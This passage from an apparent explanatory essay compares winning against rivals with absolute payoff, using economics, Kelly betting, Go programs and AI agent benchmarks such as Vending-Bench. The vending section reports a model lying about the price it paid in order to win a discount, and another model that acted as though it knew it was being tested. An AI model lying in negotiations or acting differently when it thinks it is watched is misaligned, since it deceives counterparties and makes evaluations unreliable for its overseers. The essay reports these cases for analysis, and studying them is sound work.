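| 0.75 | Multiply it by 8 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use a more detailed model of this type and conclude that the returns to intelligence level off. They divide the economy into physical work and work that people could do remotely, and assume the two complement each other. Better teaching materials, for instance, still need a classroom and a teacher. But they take their elasticity value from research on how manufacturers substitute machines for workers. Nobody has measured how well intelligence can substitute for physical inputs across an economy, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. The limit also applies only while the physical inputs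 stay fixed, so it would rise if smarter planning led to more factories and machines.

### Individuals and nations

People who gain from intelligence often do not have it themselves. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many areas, then realising that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that political power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together, and that the most powerful people are not the best at abstract reasoning.

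Patel adds that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. Yet Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks they helped it build an empire. Patel expects something similar with AI, with automated firms outcompeting others through ordinary commerce rather than one AI outwitting everybody.

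Within a country, one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages, while across countries it goes with about 6%, according to Econlib's summary of a paper by the economist Garett Jones. At those rates, a 15-point difference goes with about 16% more income within a country (1.01^15 ≈ 1.16) and 140% more across countries (1.06^15 ≈ 2.40).

These percentages are better evidence than the correlations Patel mentions. Suppose IQ adds 1% to income per point everywhere, nobody's intelligence benefits anyone else, and luck causes most of the differences between people. The correlation between IQ and income will then be weak for individuals. But good and bad luck cancel out in the average of a million people, so the correlation between countries' averages could be nearly perfect. A strong national correlation therefore doesn't show that intelligent people raise their neighbours' incomes, though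 the jump from 1% to 6% might.

Jones and Schneider (2010), in *IQ in the Production Function*, looked at immigrants to the United States, who come from different countries but work in the same economy. Immigrants earned about 1% more for each additional point of average IQ in their home country. Jones and Schneider calculate that the direct effect of IQ on workers' own productivity explains about a sixth of the world's income inequality (measured on a logarithmic scale). If they are right, most of the 6% comes from something about the country where people work. That could be the intelligence of the other people there, or the country's laws, machinery or history.

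Jones's explanation relies on jobs in which one mistake can ruin the product. Economists call this *O-ring* production, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It works like the ten-step plan described earlier, with a different worker doing each step. If one worker's success rate improves from 90% to 95%, the team succeeds 5.6% more often, but if all ten improve, it succeeds 72% more often. In Jones's model, a country's best workers do these jobs, and their productivity sets the general level of wages. Less skilled people work in a "foolproof" sector where mistakes matter less, so they earn only somewhat less than skilled workers in the same country.

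The national data are much weaker than the wage data. Most of the averages come from tables compiled by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who relied on small or unrepresentative samples for many countries and had no test results for some others. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas reviewed the studies of sub-Saharan Africa in 2010 and put the average IQ there at about 80, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. If the tables understate scores in the poorest countries, the link between IQ and national income will look stronger than it is. International school tests have much better samples. Immigrants to the United States earn more for each year of schooling if they come from countries whose pupils do well on these tests, which also suggests that skills matter. But this too is evidence about workers' own earnings, not about their effect on others.

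Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since richer countries can afford the schools, food and health care that raise test scores. Jones argues that this explains little of the relationship, and estimates that moving from the bottom tenth of countries by IQ to the top tenth would raise living standards by between 75% and 350%. The rise in test scores during the twentieth century gives some reason to doubt the higher figures. Average scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries. At 6% per point, this alone would have raised incomes by about 1.8% a year, which is nearly all the growth in a typical rich country and leaves almost none to be explained by better machines and new inventions. This calculation assumes that the higher scores reflected real gains in ability, which psychologists dispute.

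The evidence on very able people depends on what is measured. Kording and Marinescu cite a study in which cognitive ability fell slightly as earnings rose among the very highest earners. Lubinski and Benbow, who followed mathematically gifted children into adulthood, found that those in the top 0.01% achieved far more than those in the top 1%. Their measures included patents and doctorates, which reflect intellectual work more directly than salary does.

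Even the sign of a payoff can depend on whose gain counts. The economist Bryan Caplan's *Hive Mind and Open Borders* discusses what would happen, on Jones's assumptions, if anyone could live and work anywhere. World output would rise by 81%, but the living standards of people already living in rich countries would fall by 40%, so the migrants' gains would exceed the total increase in output. These figures have the same problems as the national data.

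Readers of Patel's essay objected that the distinction between individual and group may not apply to AI. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and the copies can share what they learn far more easily than people can. One owner could therefore receive benefits that, among people, would spread through a whole country. Trevithick could not charge the rest of Britain for what it gained from his engine, but a company running ten thousand copies of an equally inventive model would at least keep what the copies gained from one another.

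### From lines of code to downloads

Researchers can compare stages of production in software because programmers leave a record of nearly everything they do. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They looked at three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that complete a task on their own.

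For each developer who started using a tool, the economists found another who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier and had not adopted it. They compared how each developer's output changed from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after. They drew the comparison group from the previous year because developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

People may also adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look useful. To check for this, the economists repeated the analysis with two products that do not involve AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on coding activity. Adopting Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, was associated with a 23% rise, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer.

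| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All three generations combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

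AI makes developers 17 times as productive if we count lines of code, and 1.3 times as productive if we count releases. The often-quoted contrast between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair, because the releases figure excludes autonomous agents, which cannot release software. Without those agents, commits rise by 145%. The release figures are also less certain than the others, because that analysis excluded most developers, who had not released anything in the weeks before they adopted a tool.

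The percentages are averages over developers, so those who code little count as much as those who code a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. In the study, agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The effect on the developers' total output is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

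Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by applying the bottleneck formula to each stage. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. An elasticity of 0.25 and a θ of 0.75 best fit the autocomplete results. With those values, a tool that produced unlimited code but helped with nothing else would raise releases by only about 9%, which is roughly the increase autocomplete has already produced. Agents have done better because they also help with later stages. The calculation holds people's effort at every later stage fixed, though in practice a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

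The gains seem to vanish by the time software reaches its users. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026, and Google's and Chrome's stores also received more. But the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the three stores, judging by downloads or, for Apple, by the number of ratings. The share of new Apple apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%.

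The extra apps may be worse, or people may have only so much time to find and try new ones. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters for the payoff. If attention is the limit, a developer with better tools can still gain users at another developer's expense, while users as a group gain little. Downloads also miss some of the benefit, because they exclude software that companies write for their own use and barely measure how much a free app is worth to its users.

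These results describe tools that developers adopted by the end of 2025. Among early users of Anthropic's Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after a stronger model came out that November, so newer models may have larger effects. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that firms could form smaller teams and move people to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. That might let them release much more software with the same AI tools.

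## Why the two scores disagree, and when they agree

Win probability counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. Absolute payoff depends on the amounts, so one rare, large loss can cancel out many small gains. Someone with no skill can therefore beat a rival almost every time yet gain nothing on average.

### Two gambles

Suppose two people each have 1 unit of money, and whoever ends the day with more wins. One keeps the unit. The other stakes it on a gamble that pays 1.0101 units with probability 99% and nothing otherwise. The gambler wins 99% of the time but ends up with an average of 0.99 × 1.0101 = 1 unit, so the average gain is zero. Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, describe a stock that works this way, paying 1/(1 − ε) with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small chance of failure. Its average payoff is always 1, and making ε smaller brings its chance of beating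 a rival who holds 1 unit as close to 100% as we like.

Anyone with some savings can build a similar gamble from fair coin tosses. A gambler with $127 bets $1 on heads, doubles the stake after every loss and stops after the first win. Seven losses in a row use up the $127, so the gambler finishes $1 ahead with probability 127/128, or 99.2%, and otherwise loses everything. Finishing ahead of a rival who keeps $127 and never bets is therefore poor evidence of skill.

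The trick works only for narrow wins. If a gambler's wealth averages 1 unit and cannot fall below zero, the chance of having at least t units is at most 1/t, because a higher chance would push the average above 1. A gambler without an edge therefore has at most a 50% chance of ending up at least twice as rich as the idle rival, and at most a 10% chance of ending up at least ten times as rich. Repetition doesn't help such a gambler, though it makes a real edge more reliable. Someone who stakes everything on the 99% gamble 100 times in a row has only a 37% chance of avoiding ruin.

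Now suppose the gambler instead takes a long shot that pays 1,000 units with probability 1% and 0.9 units otherwise. This gambler loses to the idle rival 99% of the time but averages 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 10.9 units, an average gain of about 9.9 units.

The two scores would agree if the gambler could sell the long shot. A bank with thousands of similar investments might pay close to 10.9 units for it, because the bank's good and bad luck would mostly cancel out. The gambler would then have that amount for certain and beat the idle rival every time. An actor can therefore turn a large average payoff into a high win probability if somebody else will take on the risk.

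### A contest to end up richer

A rival who knows about such gambles will use them too. Robert Bell and Thomas Cover solved the resulting game in their 1980 paper *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*. In the game, two investors start with one unit each, and each wants to finish with more money than the other.

The game is easiest to understand without any stocks. Each player has 1 unit and may exchange it for any gamble that averages 1 unit and never pays less than zero, and the two gambles are independent. Keeping the unit is a bad strategy, because the rival can aim for slightly more. A gamble that pays 0 or 2 units with equal chances is also bad. Hoefkens (2021), in *Competitive Investors*, considers a rival who aims just above those two amounts and would win about 75% of the time.

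The best strategy is a gamble that is equally likely to pay any amount between 0 and 2 units. The lecture notes *Solving Games* give a short proof. A rival who ends up with 1.5 units beats this gamble 75% of the time, because three-quarters of the range lies below 1.5. In general, a rival with z units wins with probability z/2, or with certainty if z is above 2. The rival's average z is 1, so their overall chance of winning is at most 1/2. Hoefkens also proves that no other strategy guarantees this.

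Against this strategy, the 99% gamble wins only 50% of the time. The long shot wins about 46% of the time, although its average payoff is more than ten times as high. Nearly all of that average comes from the rare payoff of 1,000 units, but any payoff above 2 would have been enough to win.

*Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988) gives the best strategies when one player starts with u times as much as the other. If both use them, the richer player wins with probability 1 − 1/(2u), which is 75% for a player who is twice as rich and 95% for one who is ten times as rich. The poorer player should first stake everything on a 1-in-u chance of catching up, so someone who cares only about winning has good reason to take large risks when behind.

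Desperate risks also make sense when many players compete for first place. Alpern and Howard extend Bell and Cover's result to contests over rank, such as mutual funds competing for the highest annual return. Suppose ten players have one unit each and only the richest wins. By the same reasoning as before, a good strategy is for each player to gamble so that anyone who ends up with z units, for z up to 10, beats all nine others with probability z/10. Players still average 1 unit, but each has a 50% chance of ending up with less than 0.02 units, and most lose nearly everything. Hoefkens looked for this behaviour in the annual returns of American hedge funds and found only minor evidence of it.

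### Choosing investments

When the players can also invest, the strategy with the highest average payoff may be very unlikely to win. Suppose a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it. An investor who starts with one unit and stakes everything in each of ten rounds ends with an average of 1.2^10, or 6.2 units, but has only a 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets and otherwise ends with nothing. An investor who starts with the same amount and stakes 20% of their wealth each round averages only 1.04^10, or 1.5 units, but finishes ahead of the first investor in the other 99.4% of cases.

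The 20% comes from a rule that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. On a logarithmic scale, doubling your money and halving it are changes of equal size, and losing everything is infinitely bad. Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, derives the share to stake on a bet that succeeds with probability p and multiplies the stake by r:

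share = (pr − 1) / (r − 1).

In the example, this is (0.6 × 2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.2.

Bell and Cover proved that Kelly's rule is also the right way to invest for someone who wants to beat a rival. If an investor who follows the rule ends with wealth S\*, and any other investor in the same market ends with S, the average of S/S\* is never more than 1. If the other investor stakes everything in one round of the example, the ratio is 2/1.2 with probability 60% and zero otherwise, which averages 1. If the other investor stakes nothing, the ratio is 1/1.2 with probability 60% and 1/0.8 with probability 40%, which also averages 1.

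The gamble between 0 and 2 units already limits any fair gamble to a 50% chance of winning. An investor can therefore take that gamble first and then invest the proceeds by Kelly's rule. If U is what the gamble pays and V is what the rival gets from a fair gamble of their own, then

P(V × S ≥ U × S\*) ≤ ½ × (average of V × S/S\*) ≤ ½.

The initial gamble is necessary because Kelly's rule alone can lose very often by small amounts. If the market offers only cash and the stock that pays 1.0101 units 99% of the time, the rule puts everything in cash, and a rival who buys the stock wins 99% of the time. With the initial gamble, such small differences in wealth have almost no effect on who wins.

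The 1988 paper extends the theorem to any score that depends on the ratio of the two players' wealth and never falls when that ratio rises. Examples are the chance of ending up richer, the chance of ending up at least twice as rich, and a player's expected share of the players' combined wealth. The best initial gamble varies with the score, but the best portfolio is always the one given by Kelly's rule. This holds for any number of rounds, even if the players can watch each other's progress.

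The average number of units a player gains isn't a function of the ratio, so it is not one of these scores. Staking everything still gives the highest average payoff. The theorem links winning to long-run growth rather than to average payoff, because Kelly's rule also gives the fastest such growth.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that the logarithm is only one possible measure of how much people value money, and an unnecessarily cautious one. Stiffelman replies that Cover's results make Kelly's rule the objectively optimal way to invest. This overstates the results, which justify the rule only for somebody who wants to beat a rival or grow their money as fast as possible over many rounds, and a retired couple living on their savings may want neither.

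### What the theorem assumes

Bell and Cover assume that both investors know the true probabilities, so neither has a capability edge in forecasting. To see what an edge would be worth, we can use a formula that Stiffelman derives for bets at fair market odds:

growth rate = (market's error) − (investor's error).

The formula measures the error of an estimate q, when the true probability is p, by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). If a winning bet doubles the stake, the market's estimate of the chance of success is 50%. When the true chance is 60%, the market's error is about 0.020. An investor who knows the true chance has no error, so their wealth typically grows by about 2.0% per round. An investor who puts the chance at 55% has an error of about 0.005, so their wealth typically grows by about 1.5% per round.

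After 100 rounds, the better forecaster typically has 7.5 times their original wealth, while the other has 4.5 times, and the better forecaster is ahead about 70% of the time. The scores agree here because the same difference in growth rates raises both the payoff and the chance of winning. After 1,000 rounds, the better forecaster would be ahead about 94% of the time. But each dollar they started with would have become more than $500 million, so the other side of the bet would have changed the odds or gone bankrupt long before then. Even a perfect forecaster's wealth cannot grow faster than the market's error allows.

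The theorem also assumes that neither investor can affect the market or the other's wealth, so it applies much better to fund managers than to armies. Suppose one investor could pay 0.1 units to destroy half of the other's money. The attacker would have 0.9 units and the victim 0.5, so the attacker would be certain to win despite being poorer than before. The ratio of the attacker's wealth to the victim's would be 1.8, but the proof requires this ratio to average no more than 1. An investor who expected such an attack might hire guards or strike first, but the theorem can't be used to work out how much to spend on either.

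A version of the theorem does allow for ruin. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) applies it to lineages of organisms in a changing environment. Some desert plants, for example, produce seeds that germinate in different years, so a single drought cannot kill them all. In the model, a lineage wins by outgrowing its rival over a fixed number of generations without first dying out. If both lineages follow Kelly's rule, neither can do better by switching, as long as the risk of extinction is low. But that risk comes from the environment, not from attacks by the rival.

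Tal and Tran also find that the best strategy against a rival who does not follow Kelly's rule depends on the number of generations and on the rival. In odds chess, too, the best strategy depends on the rival.

### Half-point wins in Go

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and score points for the area they control. The player who moves second receives a bonus, typically 7.5 points, and the half-point prevents ties. A Go program can aim to win as often as possible or to win by as much as possible.

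Google's AI company DeepMind designed its Go program, AlphaGo, only to win. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver and colleagues (2016) describe first training it to predict experts' moves and then adjusting it towards winning through games against itself. They trained another part of the program to predict the winner from a given position.

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the best human player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that the program always takes the path it rates most certain to win, whatever the margin. When several moves are all certain to win, a program that counts only wins does not favor the one that wins by most. The narrow result therefore did not mean that the players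 were nearly equal, and AlphaGo had already beaten Ke in a series of online games.

KataGo, a later program, also values the score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives it a utility (a number it tries to maximise) of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adds

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

Here x is the final lead in points, x₀ is the lead the program expects when it starts to consider a move, b is the width of the board, and c sets how much the score matters. Wu first set c to 0.5 and later to 0.4. Wu included the score to make KataGo more useful for analysing people's games and for playing with handicaps.

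| Result on a full-size board | Utility, with c = 0.5 and x₀ = 0 |
|---|---|
| Loss by half a point | −1.01 |
| Win by half a point | 1.01 |
| Win by 19 points | 1.25 |
| Win by 100 points | 1.44 |

With these settings, KataGo would give up a certain half-point win for a chance to win by 19 points if the risk of losing by 19 were less than about 10%. AlphaGo would keep the certain win however small the risk. But the curve flattens, so the next 81 points are worth less than the first 19. Wu chose this shape to keep the program from playing for large but unlikely gains, as a program that maximised its average score would.

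KataGo's objective includes points as well as winning, yet it won 60% to 64% of its games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of a successor to AlphaGo, in three 400-game matches. It did so after training with about a fiftieth of the computing power ELF used. Wu made many other improvements to KataGo, however, so these matches do not isolate the effect of valuing points.

Wu also tested whether a program learns faster when trained to predict the final score and who will control each point of the board. Without those predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. A map of the final position shows which area the program misjudged, which can't be learned from the loss alone. Margins may similarly help anyone estimating a capability edge from a few contests, since they contain information that a list of winners leaves out.

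### How the prize joins the two scores

We can convert win probability into payoff if we know what the winner receives and what it costs to compete. If p is the probability of winning, then

expected gain = p × prize − cost.

At the same cost, raising p from 50% to 99% is worth 49% of the prize. That is $49 for a $100 prize and $490 million for a billion-dollar contract.

The size of the prize also determines which of the two earlier gambles is better against a rival who keeps 1 unit. Suppose the winner receives a prize of Z units on top of what they already have. The 99% gamble then has an expected gain of 0.99Z, and the long shot has an expected gain of 0.01Z + 9.9. The long shot is better on average when Z is below about 10.1, even though it nearly always loses the contest, and the 99% gamble is better when Z is above that.

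Competition can raise spending until the expected gain is zero. Suppose two firms want a $100 contract. The one that spends more on its proposal wins, and neither gets its spending back. If one firm is equally likely to spend any amount from $0 to $100, the other can win 99% of the time by spending $99. Its expected gain is 0.99 × $100 − $99, which is zero. The same is true if it spends $50 or any other amount up to $100. When both firms choose their spending at random like this, neither can do better by changing, and both gain nothing on average. A firm that wins nearly every contract may be spending nearly as much as the contracts are worth.

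### Two insurers

In the earlier insurance example, clients would pay up to $100,000 for a policy that pays out $1,000,000. Cutting the claim rate from 1% to 0.1% raised a lone insurer's profit by only $9,000 per policy, but the amount a more accurate insurer can gain changes when it has a competitor.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and ten of them will claim. The less accurate insurer can't tell which ten. If it accepts everyone, its claim rate is 1%, and it must charge at least $10,000 to break even. The more accurate insurer identifies and rejects nine of the ten, so only one of its 991 clients will claim, a rate of about 0.1%. By charging just under $10,000, it can take every client it wants. Claims cost it about $1,000 per client, so it makes about $9,000 profit on each.

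The less accurate insurer is left with the nine people its competitor refused. If it sells to them for $10,000 each, it collects $90,000 and pays out $9 million, so it will soon stop selling.

The more accurate insurer thus wins nearly every good client but earns less than a tenth of what it would earn per client without a competitor. Most of the benefit of competition goes to the clients, who pay $10,000 instead of $100,000. If the more accurate insurer's claim rate were 0.99% instead of 0.1%, it could still undercut its competitor and win the same clients, but it would earn only about $100 on each. When clients always choose the cheapest policy, a tiny edge is enough to win them, but the profit per client depends on the size of the edge.

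The payoff also depends on whether the loser can come back. If the less accurate insurer has closed for good and no one else can enter the market, the winner can raise its price to $100,000 and earn $99,000 per client. If the loser could reopen within a week, the price would have to stay near $10,000. An obstacle to the loser's return could therefore multiply the winner's profit by 11 without improving its forecasts.

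### Superstars

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can lead to large differences in income. First, lesser talent is often a poor substitute for greater talent. Hearing several mediocre singers does not add up to hearing one outstanding singer, and most patients would pay more than 10% extra for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives. Second, some performers can serve a huge audience with about the same effort as a small one. A singer can do this through recordings, but a surgeon has to operate on one patient at a time.

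Suppose everybody would pay $10 to hear one singer and $9.90 to hear another. Each performs in a 1,000-seat hall, and far more people want to come than the two halls can hold. The better singer earns $10,000 a night and the other $9,900, so a 1% difference in what listeners will pay leads to a 1% difference in income.

Now suppose both can sell recordings to a million people at no cost per copy, and each person buys only one. Even if the second singer cuts the price almost to zero, the better singer can charge nearly 10 cents more and sell to everyone. The better singer earns about $100,000 and the other almost nothing, though neither sings any better or worse than before. In real markets tastes differ, so the second singer would keep some listeners.

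In this example, the better singer earns the 10-cent advantage multiplied by the million buyers. A small advantage in a large market can therefore produce a large income, so the gap between two people's earnings is a poor guide to the gap in their abilities.

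## AI systems scored by rank and by money

AI developers sell to a huge shared market, so a slightly better model could earn far more than its nearest rival, as with Rosen's singers. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models trained on small budgets will become nearly as good as the most expensive ones. Pilz and colleagues argue that the biggest spenders may keep winning even if their lead becomes small. The two arguments are compatible because being ahead could remain valuable even as the gap between models shrinks.

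### Small budgets and large ones

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The model's *loss* measures how bad its predictions are. The lower the probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher the loss. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula that other researchers fitted to earlier models:

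loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is the number of calculations in the training. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes almost 90 times as many calculations.

Suppose two developers each start with a training budget of $1,000. The small developer's budget never changes, while the large developer's grows about 3.6 times every year, as the budgets of leading companies have done. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which gives them 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each calculation 2.8 times as effective. The formula then gives these results:

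| Years | Large developer's budget | Small developer's loss above the floor | Large developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years. After that, the large developer has so little left to improve that the small developer starts catching up, even with exponentially growing budgets. With an older estimate of the exponent relating loss to computing (0.057 instead of 0.155), the gap peaks at about ten years.

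Some of the assumptions favour the small developer, such as the assumption that it gets every new algorithm as soon as the large one does. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading companies have become secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that both developers' models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether their conclusion holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since these can go beyond imitating people.

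Most people pay to use somebody else's model rather than train their own, and for them the gap should close faster. By the slowest estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the price of running a model of given quality falls to a ninth every year. This fits prices on a public leaderboard, where models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For training, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed to be constant or growing among models with published sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues call these data inconclusive.

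### Why a small lead can still win

Pilz and colleagues consider the same fall in training costs. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. More people can therefore afford a given level of performance, but anyone who can still spend $1,000 can now get better performance. If all developers benefit equally from this, the largest investors stay ahead and discover new capabilities first.

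Their model doesn't specify how steeply performance rises with spending, so it can't predict the size of the lead. They accept that diminishing returns, or a ceiling on useful performance, would shrink it. But they expect leaders to keep dominating zero-sum contests with only a marginal advantage. They also expect some leaders to keep customers for reasons other than quality, such as the inconvenience of switching away from a chatbot built into an office program. Gundlach and colleagues concede the point about contests, which they compare to running races.

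The table shows how both papers can be right. Suppose two models play a game in which the first to make a mistake loses, and each model's error rate is proportional to its loss above the floor. The large developer's model then wins 64% of games after three years, 88% after ten and 95% after fifteen, although the gap in loss is only a sixth as large in year 15 as in year 3. Its chance of winning rises because it depends on the ratio of the two error rates, which grows by about 22% a year.

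A different rule could reverse this result. If the game stops after a fixed number of moves and counts as a draw when neither side has made a mistake, nearly all games will eventually be draws, as in chess between near-perfect players. The fifteen-year figures also assume that someone will spend $200 billion training one model.

Gundlach and colleagues offer another measure of the gap, which is how much text an ideal observer would need to identify the better model with 95% confidence. The observer knows what probability each model gave to every token, and needs on average

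number of tokens = 2.65 / gap in loss.

This comes to about 13 tokens after three years and 79 after fifteen. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the increase as the models becoming harder to tell apart. But 79 tokens is only about 60 words, so a tiny advantage on each token still adds up quickly. The token count doesn't measure whether customers would notice that advantage or pay for it.

### Running a vending machine

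Some tests of AI agents allow a direct comparison of the two scores. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It must find suppliers by email, negotiate prices, restock the machine and pay a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business. The model's score is the money in its bank account at the end. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can undercut, trade with or help one another.

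Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI did in both versions in September 2026.

| Model | Alone (average of six runs) | In competition (average of four games) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

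GPT-6 Sol came first on both measures and won three of the four games. The other two models ranked in opposite order on the two measures, but only $164 separated them in competition. Together the three models made 22% less in competition than they did alone, and even the winner made less than it would have without rivals.

The top places did change in an earlier contest. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 running a vending machine alone, against $9,619 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the two competed in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The Chinese model Kimi K3 made about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance in the competition, at $11,182, but that figure is its average from running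 a machine alone.

A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the competitors are. On a version of the solo leaderboard from before the September test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first with $15,515, Opus 5 second with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 third with $10,937. Astra led Opus 5 by over $4,300, while Opus 5 led Opus 4.7 by only $245. Andon Labs gives Opus 5's average a margin of error of about $2,100, so a few more runs could easily have put it third.

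The best choice for a business also depends on what the model costs to run. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the simulated income were real, subtracting these fees would reduce Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

### Bargaining with suppliers

Models in these tests also bargain on their owner's behalf, sometimes dishonestly. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per can of soda, and its supplier refused to give it a discount. It then falsely told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. Opus 5.5 won the negotiation if we score it by who got their way, but the payoff depends on how much it went on to buy. Saving 35 cents per can is worth $35 on a hundred cans and $1,750 on five thousand.

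Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model from Anthropic, came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It lost money by haggling weakly and placing orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also suspected throughout that it was being tested, and recalled details from a paper describing the test. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it assumed this was part of the test. Its low rank may therefore reflect how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested more than how well it could run a shop.

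### Fifteen real businesses

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* replaces the simulation with real customers and money. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help allowed. Each business had a bank account, a website and the means to take payments and advertise. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026 and ran for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules and results.

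| Model | Average result per business | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$256 | 1 | $128 |

Astra won without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it turned away paying customers because it interpreted a rule about delivering within 24 hours too strictly. Fable made nearly all the sales, mainly of funeral programmes and of reports that builders need for permits, but spent more on advertising than it earned.

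If we pair each of Astra's businesses with each of Fable's, Astra's does better in 21 of the 25 pairs, or 84%. Yet all fifteen businesses lost money, and Astra's lost $447 in total. An owner who had left the $1,000 in the bank would have done better than every one of them. Comparing the models only with one another makes Astra's caution look like commercial skill.

The short test also favoured caution, because a business often pays for advertising weeks before it has regular customers. With more time, Fable might have learned which advertisements worked. It might also have kept losing money, since only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The results also leave out the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger.

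### Accurate forecasts and profitable bets

Forecasting tests usually score accuracy. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 464 questions about events in 2024, along with news articles from before each event. Lu used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. OpenAI's o3 had the best score of the models, 0.135, but a group of expert forecasters did better. These models are now old, but the scoring method is still common.

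A good Brier score doesn't guarantee profitable bets, because a bettor gains only from knowing something the market price doesn't already reflect. Suppose a market offers contracts on 100 questions, and each contract pays $1 if its event happens. The price equals the true chance on 90 of the questions, but on the other ten the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 70%.

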